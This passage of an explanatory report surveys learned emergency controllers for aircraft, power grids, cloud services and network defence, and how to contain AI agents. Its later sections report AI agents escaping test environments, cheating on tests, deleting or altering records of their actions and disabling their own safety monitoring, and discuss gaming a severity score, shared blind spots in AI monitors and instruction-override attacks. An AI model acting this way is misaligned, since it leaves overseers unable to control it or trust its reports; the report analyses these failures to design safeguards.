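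The hybrid helped most when the policy was only partly trained. That policy made the aircraft oscillate when used alone, but the rotation died away when the sliding-mode controller was added. When the policy was fully trained, it reached the target angle first on its own, the hybrid followed almost immediately, and the sliding-mode controller took 8 to 10 seconds longer. The hybrid gave the best overall balance because it moved the control surfaces much more smoothly than the policy alone. But the policy alone also lacked the filter, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the sliding-mode controller. All the results for the fully trained policy come from a single training run.

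Sayyed and Sinha also started the hybrid from 1,000 random conditions, with angles to the oncoming air of up to 60 degrees and yaw rates of up to 30 degrees a second. Nearly every run ended within half a degree of the target angle. The flat spin in the earlier study was outside both ranges, so these runs are good evidence about milder upsets in this simulator but little evidence about flat spins.

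### A recovery button for pilots

*An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish Aerospace system that comes closer to emergency-only authority. The system is for the Hürjet, a jet trainer. A pilot who has lost control of the undamaged aircraft activates it, and the policy moves the elevator and ailerons to return the aircraft to level flight.

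The team needed several attempts to find a suitable reward. The first version rewarded only level wings and a level flight path, and the policy kept moving the controls back and forth. Penalising changes in the commands fixed that. The next version rewarded recovering the flight path and the roll angle in a set order, and training never produced an acceptable policy. The team then noticed that the policy often exposed the pilot to negative g, which throws a pilot up against the straps, so they ended any training episode that went below −2g.

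When the nose was high, the final policy rolled the aircraft upside down, brought the flight path back to level, and then rolled upright. In one test, the aircraft was climbing at 45 degrees and banked at 100 degrees. The policy levelled the wings in about 6 seconds and the flight path in about 8. A conventional controller took about 8 seconds to level the wings, never fully levelled the flight path during the run, and exposed the pilot to negative g. In a steeper climb, the policy levelled the wings in 8 seconds, while the conventional controller took 12.

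Demir and colleagues report that experts preferred the policy across the full range of conditions, but those experts worked for the company, and the published comparison shows only two cases. The negative-g problem also shows how easily a reward can omit something important. The team found the problem by examining the manoeuvres, since a policy that hurts the pilot can still score well if the reward doesn't penalise that harm.

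Because the aircraft is intact, engineers could study the upside-down manoeuvre and write it into a fixed controller instead of giving the neural network authority. A fixed controller would be easier to verify. The learned policy would then help engineers design the emergency system without flying the aircraft itself.

### Flying on three propellers

A quadcopter that loses a propeller has undergone plant change. The remaining three no longer balance one another, so the aircraft tips over and starts to spin. Habib, Maqsood and Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to keep such a quadcopter hovering about 100 metres up.

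Their first method, dynamic programming, uses the reward to choose the best motor command at each step. With one reward for both height and rotation, the quadcopter spun faster and faster and could not hold its height, so Habib and colleagues switched between two rewards. Below 10 radians a second, or about one and a half turns, the controller tried to hold its height. Above that, it ignored height and slowed the spin by briefly shutting down two motors and running the third at full speed. It then climbed back. In simulation, this kept the quadcopter in the air for 3,000 seconds.

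The second method trained neural networks over more than 130,000 episodes. In the best run, the aircraft hovered for 170 seconds, the maximum length of an episode. The controllers also recovered from several difficult starts, such as falling at 5 metres a second.

However, the simulation ignored the aerodynamic forces on the body, which matter for an aircraft spinning in moving air. The designers also specified the failure in advance, so the controllers didn't have to identify which propeller had failed. Conventional controllers had already handled the same failure. Habib and colleagues list one from 2011 that achieved 300 seconds of steadily spinning flight, so justifying the use of learning here would require a direct comparison.

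### Shedding load after a fault

Load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers, suits reinforcement learning better because there are hundreds of places to do it, very little time to act, and a clear measure of success. After a short circuit, equipment disconnects the fault and the voltage should quickly recover. But on a hot day, the brief drop in voltage can stall the motors in home air conditioners, which then draw so much current that the voltage stays low for several seconds. Disconnecting some customers near these motors helps it recover.

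Huang and colleagues used a standard for this recovery in their 2019 study. Once the fault has gone, the voltage must return to at least 80 per cent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within 1.5 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the controller received a reward of

−260 × (voltage shortfall) − 150 × (load shed)

with a small extra penalty for trying to cut off customers who had already lost power. If the voltage anywhere they monitored was still below 95 per cent four seconds after the fault, the reward was −1,000.

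Suppose one point on the grid is at 85 per cent a second after the fault, when it should be at 90. The penalty for this shortfall of 0.05 is 13 points every tenth of a second. Shedding 0.1 units of load, on the study's scale, brings a single penalty of 15 points, so it is worthwhile if it ends the shortfall at least two-tenths of a second sooner. The researchers tuned these weights by hand, and the weights determine how many customers should lose power for a faster recovery.

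They tested the controller on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. At each step, the controller could shed a fifth of the load at any of three buses. The 960 test scenarios combined four levels of demand, two sets of air-conditioner settings, 30 fault locations and four fault durations. Of these, 462 needed load shedding, and the learned controller scored better than conventional relays in 92 per cent of those. Each relay reacts to its local voltage without communicating with the others, so the relays can shed load unnecessarily. In one scenario they cut 120 megawatts at a bus where the learned controller cut nothing.

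A second comparison tested how well the learned controller coped with an inaccurate model, against an optimiser that used a model of the grid to plan its actions. The learned controller did better in 57 per cent of cases when the model was accurate. It did better in 91 per cent when the researchers raised two settings for how air conditioners stall by 10 per cent, without updating either controller. This is useful evidence that a learned controller can tolerate some error in its simulator, but the test covers only one kind of error, of one size. The optimiser was also too slow for a real emergency, needing an average of 24 seconds of computing for an eight-second event, compared with 0.13 seconds for the neural network.

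### The Texas grid and the other 0.3 per cent

A later study, *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), used a synthetic model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. Its controller received 726 measurements and could shed up to a fifth of the load at each of 258 buses every tenth of a second.

Training on the whole grid at once was too hard, so the researchers first trained a separate policy for each large load centre on random faults, then gave it extra practice on the cases where it scored badly. Finally, they trained the policies together, because a fault between two cities may require both policies to act. A filter based on the voltage standard blocked unnecessary load shedding. Training took about 110 hours on 840 processor cores.

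The preprint's abstract reports 26 per cent less load shed on average than with conventional relays, and a better score in 99.7 per cent of 56,000 test scenarios. The abstract of the published version, *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), repeats both figures. But in the preprint's results, the 99.7 per cent figure is for the 14,000 training scenarios. The results for the 56,000 new scenarios are a little worse.

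| Scenarios | Number | What the learned controller did |
|---|---|---|
| Training, all | 14,000 | Scored better than the relays in 99.74 per cent |
| Training, no shedding needed | 2,687 | Shed nothing in any of them |
| New, shedding needed | 37,038 | Scored better than the relays in 94.1 per cent |
| New, no shedding needed | 18,962 | Shed nothing in 18,914 and cut customers off needlessly in 48 |

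The other 0.3 per cent is therefore about 36 training scenarios. The learned controller failed to beat the relays in about 2,170 of the new scenarios that needed shedding. Even if every case in which it correctly did nothing counts as a success, its overall success rate on new scenarios is about 96 per cent.

It is harder to tell how serious those 2,170 cases were, because a lower score could mean either that the controller shed slightly too much load or that the voltage never recovered. The difference matters a great deal for an emergency system, but Huang and colleagues do not separate the two. They say only that a small number of extreme cases still need backup controls.

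The controller usually did better than the relays in the new scenarios, which had different fault locations and patterns of supply and demand. After one fault near Dallas, it shed about 1,300 megawatts and the voltage recovered to the required level. The relays shed more than 1,750 megawatts, but at the wrong times and places, and the voltage did not recover enough.

The 48 needless cuts are false takeovers, and they occurred in about one in 400 faults that needed no action. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many customers lose power each time, which the preprint does not report.

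Huang and colleagues also kept the conventional relays but gave them longer delays, so that the learned controller acts first in an emergency and the relays shed load if the voltage stays low. This is a sensible backup if the controller does too little, but the relays cannot undo a needless cut. The relays were also in the simulation during training, so the controller could learn to work with them.

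### Where to split a grid

Sometimes shedding load is not enough and operators have to split the grid before a disturbance spreads. Huang (2023) lists this controlled islanding among the usual emergency measures. The problem is to choose which lines to open so that each island can supply its own customers. If island k has generation Gₖ and demand Lₖ, a simple version minimises the total shortfall,

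Σ max(0, Lₖ − Gₖ)

Each island must also stay connected internally, keep its remaining lines within their limits, and avoid combining generators that are falling out of step with each other.

In a hypothetical grid, four areas are connected in a ring, A to B to C to D and back to A. The generators in A and C are falling out of step and must end up in different islands.

| Area | Generation (MW) | Demand (MW) |
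|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 600 |
| B | 300 | 600 |
| C | 700 | 500 |
| D | 400 | 600 |

Opening two lines leaves four possibilities. Putting A with B and C with D balances both islands exactly. Putting A with D and B with C leaves the second island 100 megawatts short. Isolating C leaves the other three areas 200 megawatts short, and isolating A leaves the others 300 megawatts short.

The first split is clearly best if the line from A to B can carry the required 300 megawatts. If damage has reduced the line's limit to 150, B is 150 megawatts short and the second split is better. So a controller with out-of-date information about the network can choose the wrong split even if it solves the problem perfectly.

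Real grids also have far more possible configurations. Forty lines that can each be open or closed have about a trillion combinations, and operators may have only seconds to choose one. A learned controller is attractive because most of the computing happens beforehand, in training. It could take line flows and generator speeds as input, choose which lines to open, and be penalized in training for unserved demand and unstable islands.

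There is less evidence for using AI in controlled islanding than in load shedding. Huang and colleagues write that they have applied their methods to islanding, but the Texas study gives results only for load shedding. Mistakes in islanding are also harder to correct. A controller that sheds too little load can shed more a tenth of a second later, but after a bad split, operators must match the islands' frequency and timing before they can reconnect them.

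### Safety checks and unfamiliar faults

A reward can discourage dangerous actions but cannot rule them out. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* that reinforcement learning usually cannot guarantee the safety of the system it controls. They developed a safer training method for load shedding and tested it on the 39-bus grid, including on faults not used in training.

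Another approach checks each action just before it happens, as in runtime assurance. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a learned policy proposes disconnecting a line or doing nothing. A safety shield then simulates the grid one step ahead and blocks the action if it would load any line above 98 per cent of its limit. Malik trained the policy on a small grid and tested it with a line forced out of service.

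On average over 20 runs, the full design survived all 200 time steps, with the most heavily loaded line at 85 per cent of its limit. A plain learned policy lasted about 50 steps and overloaded a line by 21 per cent. With a shield added, the plain policy lasted 158 steps, but the shield blocked about 24 actions per run. In the full design, the shield blocked one action every four runs.

The full design had almost no advantage on a larger grid, where the plain policy also survived all 200 steps. The plain policy's peak line loading was 88 per cent, against 87 per cent for the full design. Malik nevertheless concludes that plain reinforcement learning is insufficient for safety-critical grid control. The paper contains a leftover drafting note about replacing its charts, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

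In these tests, the shield also has the advantage of predicting each action's effect with the simulator's own model, so its predictions should be very accurate. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for this model. Such a substitute would be hardest to build for a collapsing grid.

*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) looked at faults that were absent from training. Each of the ten generators on the 39-bus grid had a battery and its own neural network. Each network could charge or discharge its battery to steady its generator, using local measurements and the speeds of the two generators most closely linked to it.

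Earlier learned controllers that imitated a central controller matched its commands closely on recorded data but did not reliably stabilise the grid after unfamiliar faults. Al-Refai and colleagues started with imitation, then rewarded the networks for stabilising the grid. They trained the networks on five faults and tested them on those and three new ones, with three clearing times for each fault. The grid stabilised in all 24 trials, taking 72 per cent less time on average than with a centralised controller.

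Only nine of those trials involved new faults, and the three faults chosen may not be a fair sample of future ones. If they were, nine trials without a failure would support a failure chance below about 30 per cent. After each fault, the method uses the layout of the damaged network to recalculate which generators are most closely linked. It therefore depends on information about what has changed, which may be late or wrong in a real cascade. The simulation tracks only the generators' speeds and angles, so it does not cover voltage collapse.

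### Training and testing on the same model

These studies have far larger samples than the flight tests, which often had only one flight per condition. But large samples help only with things that vary between tests. The 56,000 Texas scenarios combine 280 fault locations with 200 patterns of supply and demand, and all use one model of how the equipment behaves, which Huang and colleagues say is normal practice in the industry. If that model is wrong about how motors or generators respond to very low voltage, all 56,000 results share the error, and running more scenarios with the same model would not correct it.

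A grid model is most likely to be wrong in an emergency, which is when the AI system would take over. Engineers can check the model against measurements every day in normal operation, but they have few collapses to check it against. The air-conditioner model in Huang and colleagues' 2019 study represents a huge number of separate machines as one, with uncertain settings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there are always "reality gaps" between simulated and real grids. A cascade also depends on when protection systems disconnect individual generators, as in the Iberian blackout, and a modeling error in one generator's settings can change everything that follows.

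Learning can make a simulator's errors more harmful, because training rewards any action that works in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. A relay with a simple voltage threshold is less efficient, but it is not tuned as closely to the simulator's errors.

The usual remedy is to vary the model at random during training. Sayyed and Sinha varied the aircraft's mass, its aerodynamics and the wind while training their final policy, so it could not rely on one exact set of values. This works well when designers have the right equations and are unsure of the numbers, but varying the numbers cannot add an effect that the equations leave out. A harder test would be to train a controller in one simulator and run it in another built by a different team. The Texas, flat-spin and quadcopter studies each used the same simulator for training and testing.

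How reliable a simulation is depends on the emergency. The Hürjet policy handles an intact aircraft, and engineers can compare the simulator with flights of that aircraft, at least for the milder upsets. The F-18 model has aerodynamic data for angles of up to 90 degrees to the oncoming air, which makes a simulated flat spin believable, but nobody has such data for a wing with a hole in it. Grid studies are in between. Engineers can calculate how losing a known line changes the network, but the behaviour of thousands of customers' machines at very low voltage is much less certain.

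Grid size is another obstacle. According to Huang, a practical emergency controller must handle more than 20,000 buses, several times as many as the Texas model has.

None of these grid studies reports a learned emergency controller with authority over a live transmission grid. In 2026, Malik described the use of reinforcement learning on real power systems as still "limited". That limited use could include such a controller, but Malik names none.

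A reasonable next step would be to run such a controller on live measurements but disconnected from the circuit breakers, like the aircraft trigger discussed earlier, and count how often it would have cut customers off needlessly. Showing that this happens in fewer than one in 400 faults would take about 1,200 faults without a needless command, or three years on a grid with 400 faults a year. The test would provide much less evidence about whether the controller sheds the right load in a real collapse, because its commands would not be carried out and their effects could not be observed.

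## Trials of AI agents that respond to software, security and AI incidents

Researchers have let AI agents give real commands to running software. This is possible because they can copy a cloud service, break it on purpose and delete it afterwards, whereas testing a grid controller the same way would mean blacking out a real region.

### Which stages change the system

Engineers responding to an incident detect the problem, diagnose its cause, contain the damage, repair the fault and restore normal service. Detection and diagnosis mostly involve reading logs and measurements. The last three stages change the live system. Containment might cut a hacked computer off from the network, repair might correct a setting, and restoration might bring back data from a backup and reconnect the computer.

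The stages need not come in that order. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, point out that engineers can often get a service working again before they know why it failed, by restarting a program, reversing a recent change or moving work off a faulty machine. Diagnosis can also change the system slightly. In the *SREGym* trials (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), about a fifth of the state-changing commands from OpenAI's coding agent Codex started temporary programs, mainly to test the network.

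To respond quickly, an agent needs permission to read the system at all times. An agent with standing authority may also change the system whenever it sees a problem. An agent with emergency-only authority may do so only after somebody declares an incident or, under a stricter rule, only once the people responsible cannot act in time.

The repair trials test what an agent does with authority, but provide little evidence about when it should get that authority. The researchers either tell the agent that there is an incident or let it act throughout the test. None of the trials described here includes an engineer who fails to answer. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) argues that an agent should get a higher level of authority only when tests at that level show recovery and acceptable side effects. By that standard, a good diagnosis score does not justify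 letting an agent make repairs.

### Repairing services that researchers have broken

AIOpsLab, a test suite from Microsoft Research, runs working cloud services with simulated customer traffic and injects faults. *RIVA* (2026) describes it as testing whether agents can detect a failure, locate it, find its root cause and repair it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested their system, STRATUS, on AIOpsLab and a similar suite, ITBench, using the language model GPT-4o. STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 broken services in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 (50 per cent) in ITBench. The best rival agents using the same model repaired 6 of 13 and about 9 per cent respectively. STRATUS detected 91 per cent of AIOpsLab's failures but found the root cause of only 35 per cent.

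The ITBench score overstates how well STRATUS repairs faults. In eight of the problems, STRATUS only restarted the failing programs, and the fault disappeared because the test software did not recognise the restarted copies. Restarting a program would not fix a wrong setting or a bad disk.

Clark and colleagues built SREGym partly to close such loopholes. Its 90 problems include wrong network ports, missing settings, buggy code and damaged disks. Some runs add noise, such as an unrelated program that crashes and recovers by itself. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without noise and then with it.

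| Agent and model | Diagnosis, all problems | Repair, all problems | Repair, 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | Repair, 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62, 52 | 79, 61 | 83, 69 | 59, 31 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40, 38 | 40, 42 | 46, 49 | 13, 23 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73, 63 | 76, 76 | 72, 74 | 74, 77 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70, 59 | 64, 62 | 67, 67 | 41, 28 |

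The older problems have become fairly easy for good models. The new kinds of failure were much harder for STRATUS and Codex. Claude Code repaired the new failures about as often as the other problems. However, it correctly diagnosed only 38 per cent of them without noise and 51 per cent with noise.

One of these new failures is a retry storm. The researchers set programs to wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and to retry up to 30 times, then briefly kept the processors busy while the system was under heavy load. Replies came late, so the programs resent their requests, and the repeated requests kept the service overloaded after the processors had recovered. No agent identified both the retry settings and the resource limit that together caused this kind of failure.

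Agents often repaired faults that they had misunderstood. Repair succeeded 68 to 89 per cent of the time after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and the noise, and 22 to 62 per cent after a wrong one. Agents that misdiagnosed a fault sometimes fixed it by matching a symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes by noticing that the failure persisted and trying something else. A lucky repair is still welcome in an emergency, but someone should find out afterwards why it worked, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.

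### Sixty faults in an hour

Real incidents overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour into each of three running applications, with around six active at a time. Each agent got a turn every two minutes and had to work out from a stream of alerts what was broken. It earned a third of the credit for connecting an alert to a fault, a third for locating the fault, and a third for repairing it.

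The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and almost none of that came from repairs. The second best, at 33.5, was a fixed set of rules with no language model. It also had the highest repair rate, narrowly, at 2.4 per cent. The best method also used rules to group alerts, and called a language model once per turn to diagnose them and plan repairs.

The test was deliberately harsh, as each fault went away after 4 to 12 minutes and later repairs scored nothing. One agent faced with a bad software version tried two useless setting changes and a patch that the safety checks rejected. It then correctly rolled back the release, but the fault expired two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect. When a run had only five faults, one of the agents fully resolved 17 per cent of them, compared with none in the longer run.

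Some agents left customers worse off than if no agent had acted. Tian and colleagues measured damage as the amount of customer traffic that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, and compared it with an identical run without an agent. Four methods increased the damage by 24 to 51 per cent when they used the model Kimi K2.5, but reduced it by 6 to 23 per cent when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. Changing the model therefore changed the sign of s₁ − s₀ in the earlier formula. These figures are rough because each averages only three runs. One agent directed 22 per cent of its actions at services outside the incident with one model, and 35 per cent with the other. Automation without a language model can also do harm, as the AWS outage of October 2025 showed.

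Neither trial used the strongest models of late 2026, and Tian and colleagues kept the cost of each run under $8. Newer models would probably score higher. An operator should still compare a newer model with doing nothing and with a good set of rules before giving it authority to make repairs, because several of the agents in these trials did worse than both.

### Keep the change or undo it

STRATUS has a rule meant to stop an agent from making things worse. It measures the severity of an incident as

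w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w reflect how much each matters. A service promise might be that 99 per cent of pages load within a second. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then carries out a plan of at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. Only one agent may change the system at a time.

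Suppose the weights are 1, 3 and 2, and an incident begins with four alerts, two broken promises and one unhealthy machine. The severity is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. The agent moves programs off the unhealthy machine. While they restart, alerts rise to seven and broken promises to three, which raises the severity to 18. Once they are running again, four alerts, one broken promise and the unhealthy machine remain. The severity is now 9, so the change stays. The agent then installs a faulty new version of one program, and the severity rises to 17. STRATUS undoes the installation, which returns the severity to 9, and the agent can try something else.

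STRATUS solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and try again, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs apparently left the services harder to fix. Undoing and retrying took time, and STRATUS averaged over 13 minutes per problem.

Chen and colleagues prove that, between repairs, the severity never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nothing changes while the agents are only reading. The second assumption often fails in a real emergency. Suppose a spreading overload would raise the severity from 9 to 15, and a repair holds it to 12. The rule undoes the repair because 12 is higher than 9. The rule can also keep a harmful change if the system is recovering anyway.

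The score covers only what its designers chose to count. An agent that switched off a noisy alert would lower the measured severity without helping anyone, and one that leaked customer records might not change it. So the agent must not be able to alter the measurements used to evaluate it, and some actions must be banned regardless of their effect on the score.

### What undo cannot reach

| Action | Reversible? | What remains afterwards |
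|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | Yes, if the agent saved the old value | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restart a program | No, though the program usually recovers | Unsaved work and traces of an intruder in memory are gone |
| Cut a machine off from the network | Yes | Its users had no service |
| Reinstall a machine from a clean copy | Only if somebody copied the disk first | Local files and evidence may be gone |
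| Delete data that has no backup | No | The loss |
| Send private data or a password outside | No | Outsiders may keep the data, though a new password makes the old one useless |

STRATUS rejects destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones. When the agent asks to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to backup storage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that changes reaching outside systems are difficult to undo perfectly. *L3M* (2026) describes software for controlling agents. It has a separate category for actions where the software can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have seen the effect. The software cannot undo sending code to an outside server, because it cannot make people who have read the code forget it.

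Even an ordinary file can be hard to restore properly. *Cordon* (2026) reports tests on 15 failed agent tasks. A plain restore left 73 unwanted changes, and none of the tasks could resume. Cordon's rollback left no unwanted changes, and all 15 tasks resumed.

Agents can also lose track of what they have done. If the connection drops just after an agent sends a command to switch traffic to another server, the command may or may not have worked, and sending it again may repeat the change. In *UndoBench* (2026), the more careful agents first checked whether the change had taken effect. When they had no way to check, such as after trying to add a line to a log they could not read, they did not resend the command.

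Another approach limits the actions an agent can propose. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design with a read-only diagnosis agent and a planning agent that can propose only seven kinds of action. A small trusted program checks each proposal before it is carried out, so safety does not depend on the agents' judgement. This is the same idea as runtime assurance. It should suit emergencies because engineers can test these kinds of action in advance, even if they cannot predict the incident. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, finds that the evidence for such practices, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

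### Defending a network

In a security incident, the defender faces an opponent who reacts. Since about 2021, the main public trials of defenders trained by machine learning have been the CAGE challenges, in which competing programs each protect a simulated network. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges used a small company network and the third used a network of drones.

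According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the network in the second challenge had 13 computers in three zones. The attacker started among the ordinary users' machines and tried to reach an operational server. The defender could watch, analyse a machine, remove a malicious program, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy.

Learned defenders did well on these terms. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning entry lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the more direct of two attackers. Because the defender lost 10 points for every step that an operational server was compromised, the paper concludes that, on average, the server was never compromised. But the average could still hide rare, severe failures. If the attacker held the server for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred, the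 average loss would rise by only 5 points.

The entry also got a perfect score of zero against an attacker that did nothing. This is encouraging, because a defender that reacts when there is no attack would cause many false takeovers. But the attackers were fixed programs known in advance, and a real intruder is unlikely to behave like either of the two active ones. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge trained one policy against each active attacker and another to choose between them.

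*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the fourth challenge, stresses that isolating or restoring a machine has a downside whether or not anyone had hacked it. The audit found that the simulator deducted one point for each restoration, although the published reward tables did not list this penalty. A defender's score therefore depends partly on a penalty that the defender's designers may not have known about.

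The right price varies from machine to machine. If p is the chance that an intruder controls a machine, L the damage that isolation would prevent and c the cost of isolating it, then isolation is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose an intrusion would do 100 units of harm. Isolating an office laptop does 1 unit, so a 2 per cent suspicion is enough to justify it. Isolating the server that takes customers' payments does 40, so the defender should be more than 40 per cent sure. In a hospital, the machine might run equipment that a patient depends on, and isolating it could do more harm than the intrusion. With a single threshold for the whole network, the defender will isolate too many important machines or too few laptops.

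Defenders that learn their response policy through reinforcement learning are still a research subject, and the audit reports none known to be in real use. It also notes that companies already let fixed rules isolate or reinstall machines without human approval, so the choice is usually between two kinds of automation.

### Five hours to take over a company network

The main argument for automatic containment is speed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack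 a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9, no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders might have noticed the model, and five hours is enough for an attentive team to act, so the result does not show that only a machine can respond in time. Still, it shows that a company whose staff don't check alerts until the next morning could lose its whole network overnight.

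The price and number of attacks may matter more than how long any one attack takes. At $50 a run, an attacker can try hundreds of companies at once, or the same company every night. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, with greater speed, scale and persistence. The weaknesses they used were all familiar. Individual steps can also be much faster than the whole attack. According to the CAGE audit, an intruder can move between machines in minutes, after which isolating the first machine no longer helps much.

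All this supports giving some system permission to isolate machines when nobody answers. It doesn't favour a learned system over a fixed rule, because cutting off a laptop requires little intelligence. A language model could help more with judging which alerts are real. The agency's David Chismon is less optimistic about defence. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. A defender's mistake can stop the business, whereas a failed attack does the attacker very little harm.

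An attacker may also exploit the trigger. If a certain pattern of traffic always makes the responder isolate a server, an intruder can imitate that pattern to shut down the company's services. A cap on how many machines the responder may isolate in an hour would limit the damage, as would a list of servers that only a person may disconnect. But an attacker who knows the cap could use it up with decoys, so a person would need to step in soon after the responder reaches it.

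### When an AI agent causes the incident

Emergency authority can also protect a company from its own agents. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of its systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Shepparton News reports that the agents were trying to cheat on tests or gain more freedom of movement, and that some models deleted or altered records of their actions. OpenAI said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. AISI also disclosed on its blog that agents in a routine security test had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations.

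In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

The quickest response is to suspend the agent automatically. The trigger can be simple, such as any attempt to change the monitoring software or contact a computer outside an approved list. A false suspension usually causes only a delay, so the threshold can be low. But suspension can leave a job half done. If an agent is stopped while converting a database, half the records may be in the old format and half in the new, and the service may be unable to read either. The emergency system therefore needs an undo record that the agent cannot alter. It should also keep its logs where the agent cannot access them, given what happened to OpenAI's logs.

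Suspending one program may not be enough, because an agent can start other programs or schedule tasks for later. Withdrawing the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems) also stops those programs and tasks if they use the same credentials. If the agent has found someone else's credentials, the emergency system must also cut its network connection, and someone must replace every credential it could have read. Martin's September article reports that models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means that included reusing exposed credentials.

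The agent's ordinary work still needs to be done while it is suspended. If it was answering customers, a simple form could collect their questions. If it was adjusting a service's capacity, a fixed rule could add servers whenever the load passed 70 per cent. This is the usual Simplex order, in which simple software takes over from complex software. Engineers should switch to the simple software from time to time, for the same reasons that AWS distrusts unused backups. Someone other than the suspended agent should decide when to hand control back.

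### A responder with the same blind spots

A second AI agent assigned to watch the first can fail for the same reasons if it uses the same model. The two agents have had the same training, so they may make the same mistakes, and a misleading line in a log could cause errors in both. An attacker who finds words that make the model ignore its instructions can use them against either agent. If the company that supplies the model has an outage, the second agent stops along with the one it is supposed to rescue.

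In one SREGym test, Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional errors. Claude Code and one of the two versions of STRATUS, which both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the same mistake. In every run that Clark and colleagues describe, both agents blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk. This doesn't prove that the shared model caused the mistake, because the fault may simply have been hard to diagnose, and Clark and colleagues do not give a comparable account of Codex. But a second opinion from either agent would have confirmed the other's wrong diagnosis.

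Changing the model does not remove the problem. All the agents in the trial, which ran on three different models, tended to settle on the first plausible fault they found when there was background noise. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the fault they had settled on. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

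A model can still be a good checker of agents that run on it if it has better information than they do. Clark and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark the diagnoses, including those of agents that ran on it, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 out of 100. But it was given the correct answer and a checklist of nine questions. A responder in a real incident has neither, so it needs independent facts, such as a disk's own error counts or the result of a test purchase. A fixed rule is better still for suspending an agent that has touched its own monitoring, because the rule does not read the agent's explanation.

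## Emergency systems in service and what their users think of them

Pilots already fly with two emergency systems that can take control from them, and both follow fixed rules. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls US Air Force fighters out of dives before they hit the ground. Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a light aircraft after its pilot collapses. Both systems need an undamaged aircraft, so their engineers could rehearse the emergency in flight as often as they liked. It was harder to predict how a capable pilot would behave with such a system on board.

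### Pulling up at the last moment

A pilot can fly a working fighter into the ground. Hard turns can make the pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain, and a conscious pilot can lose track of which way is up or watch a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes in the Air Force's F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

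Older systems sounded a warning and relied on the pilot to act. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why that was not enough. False alarms reduced pilots' trust, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a disoriented one might misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

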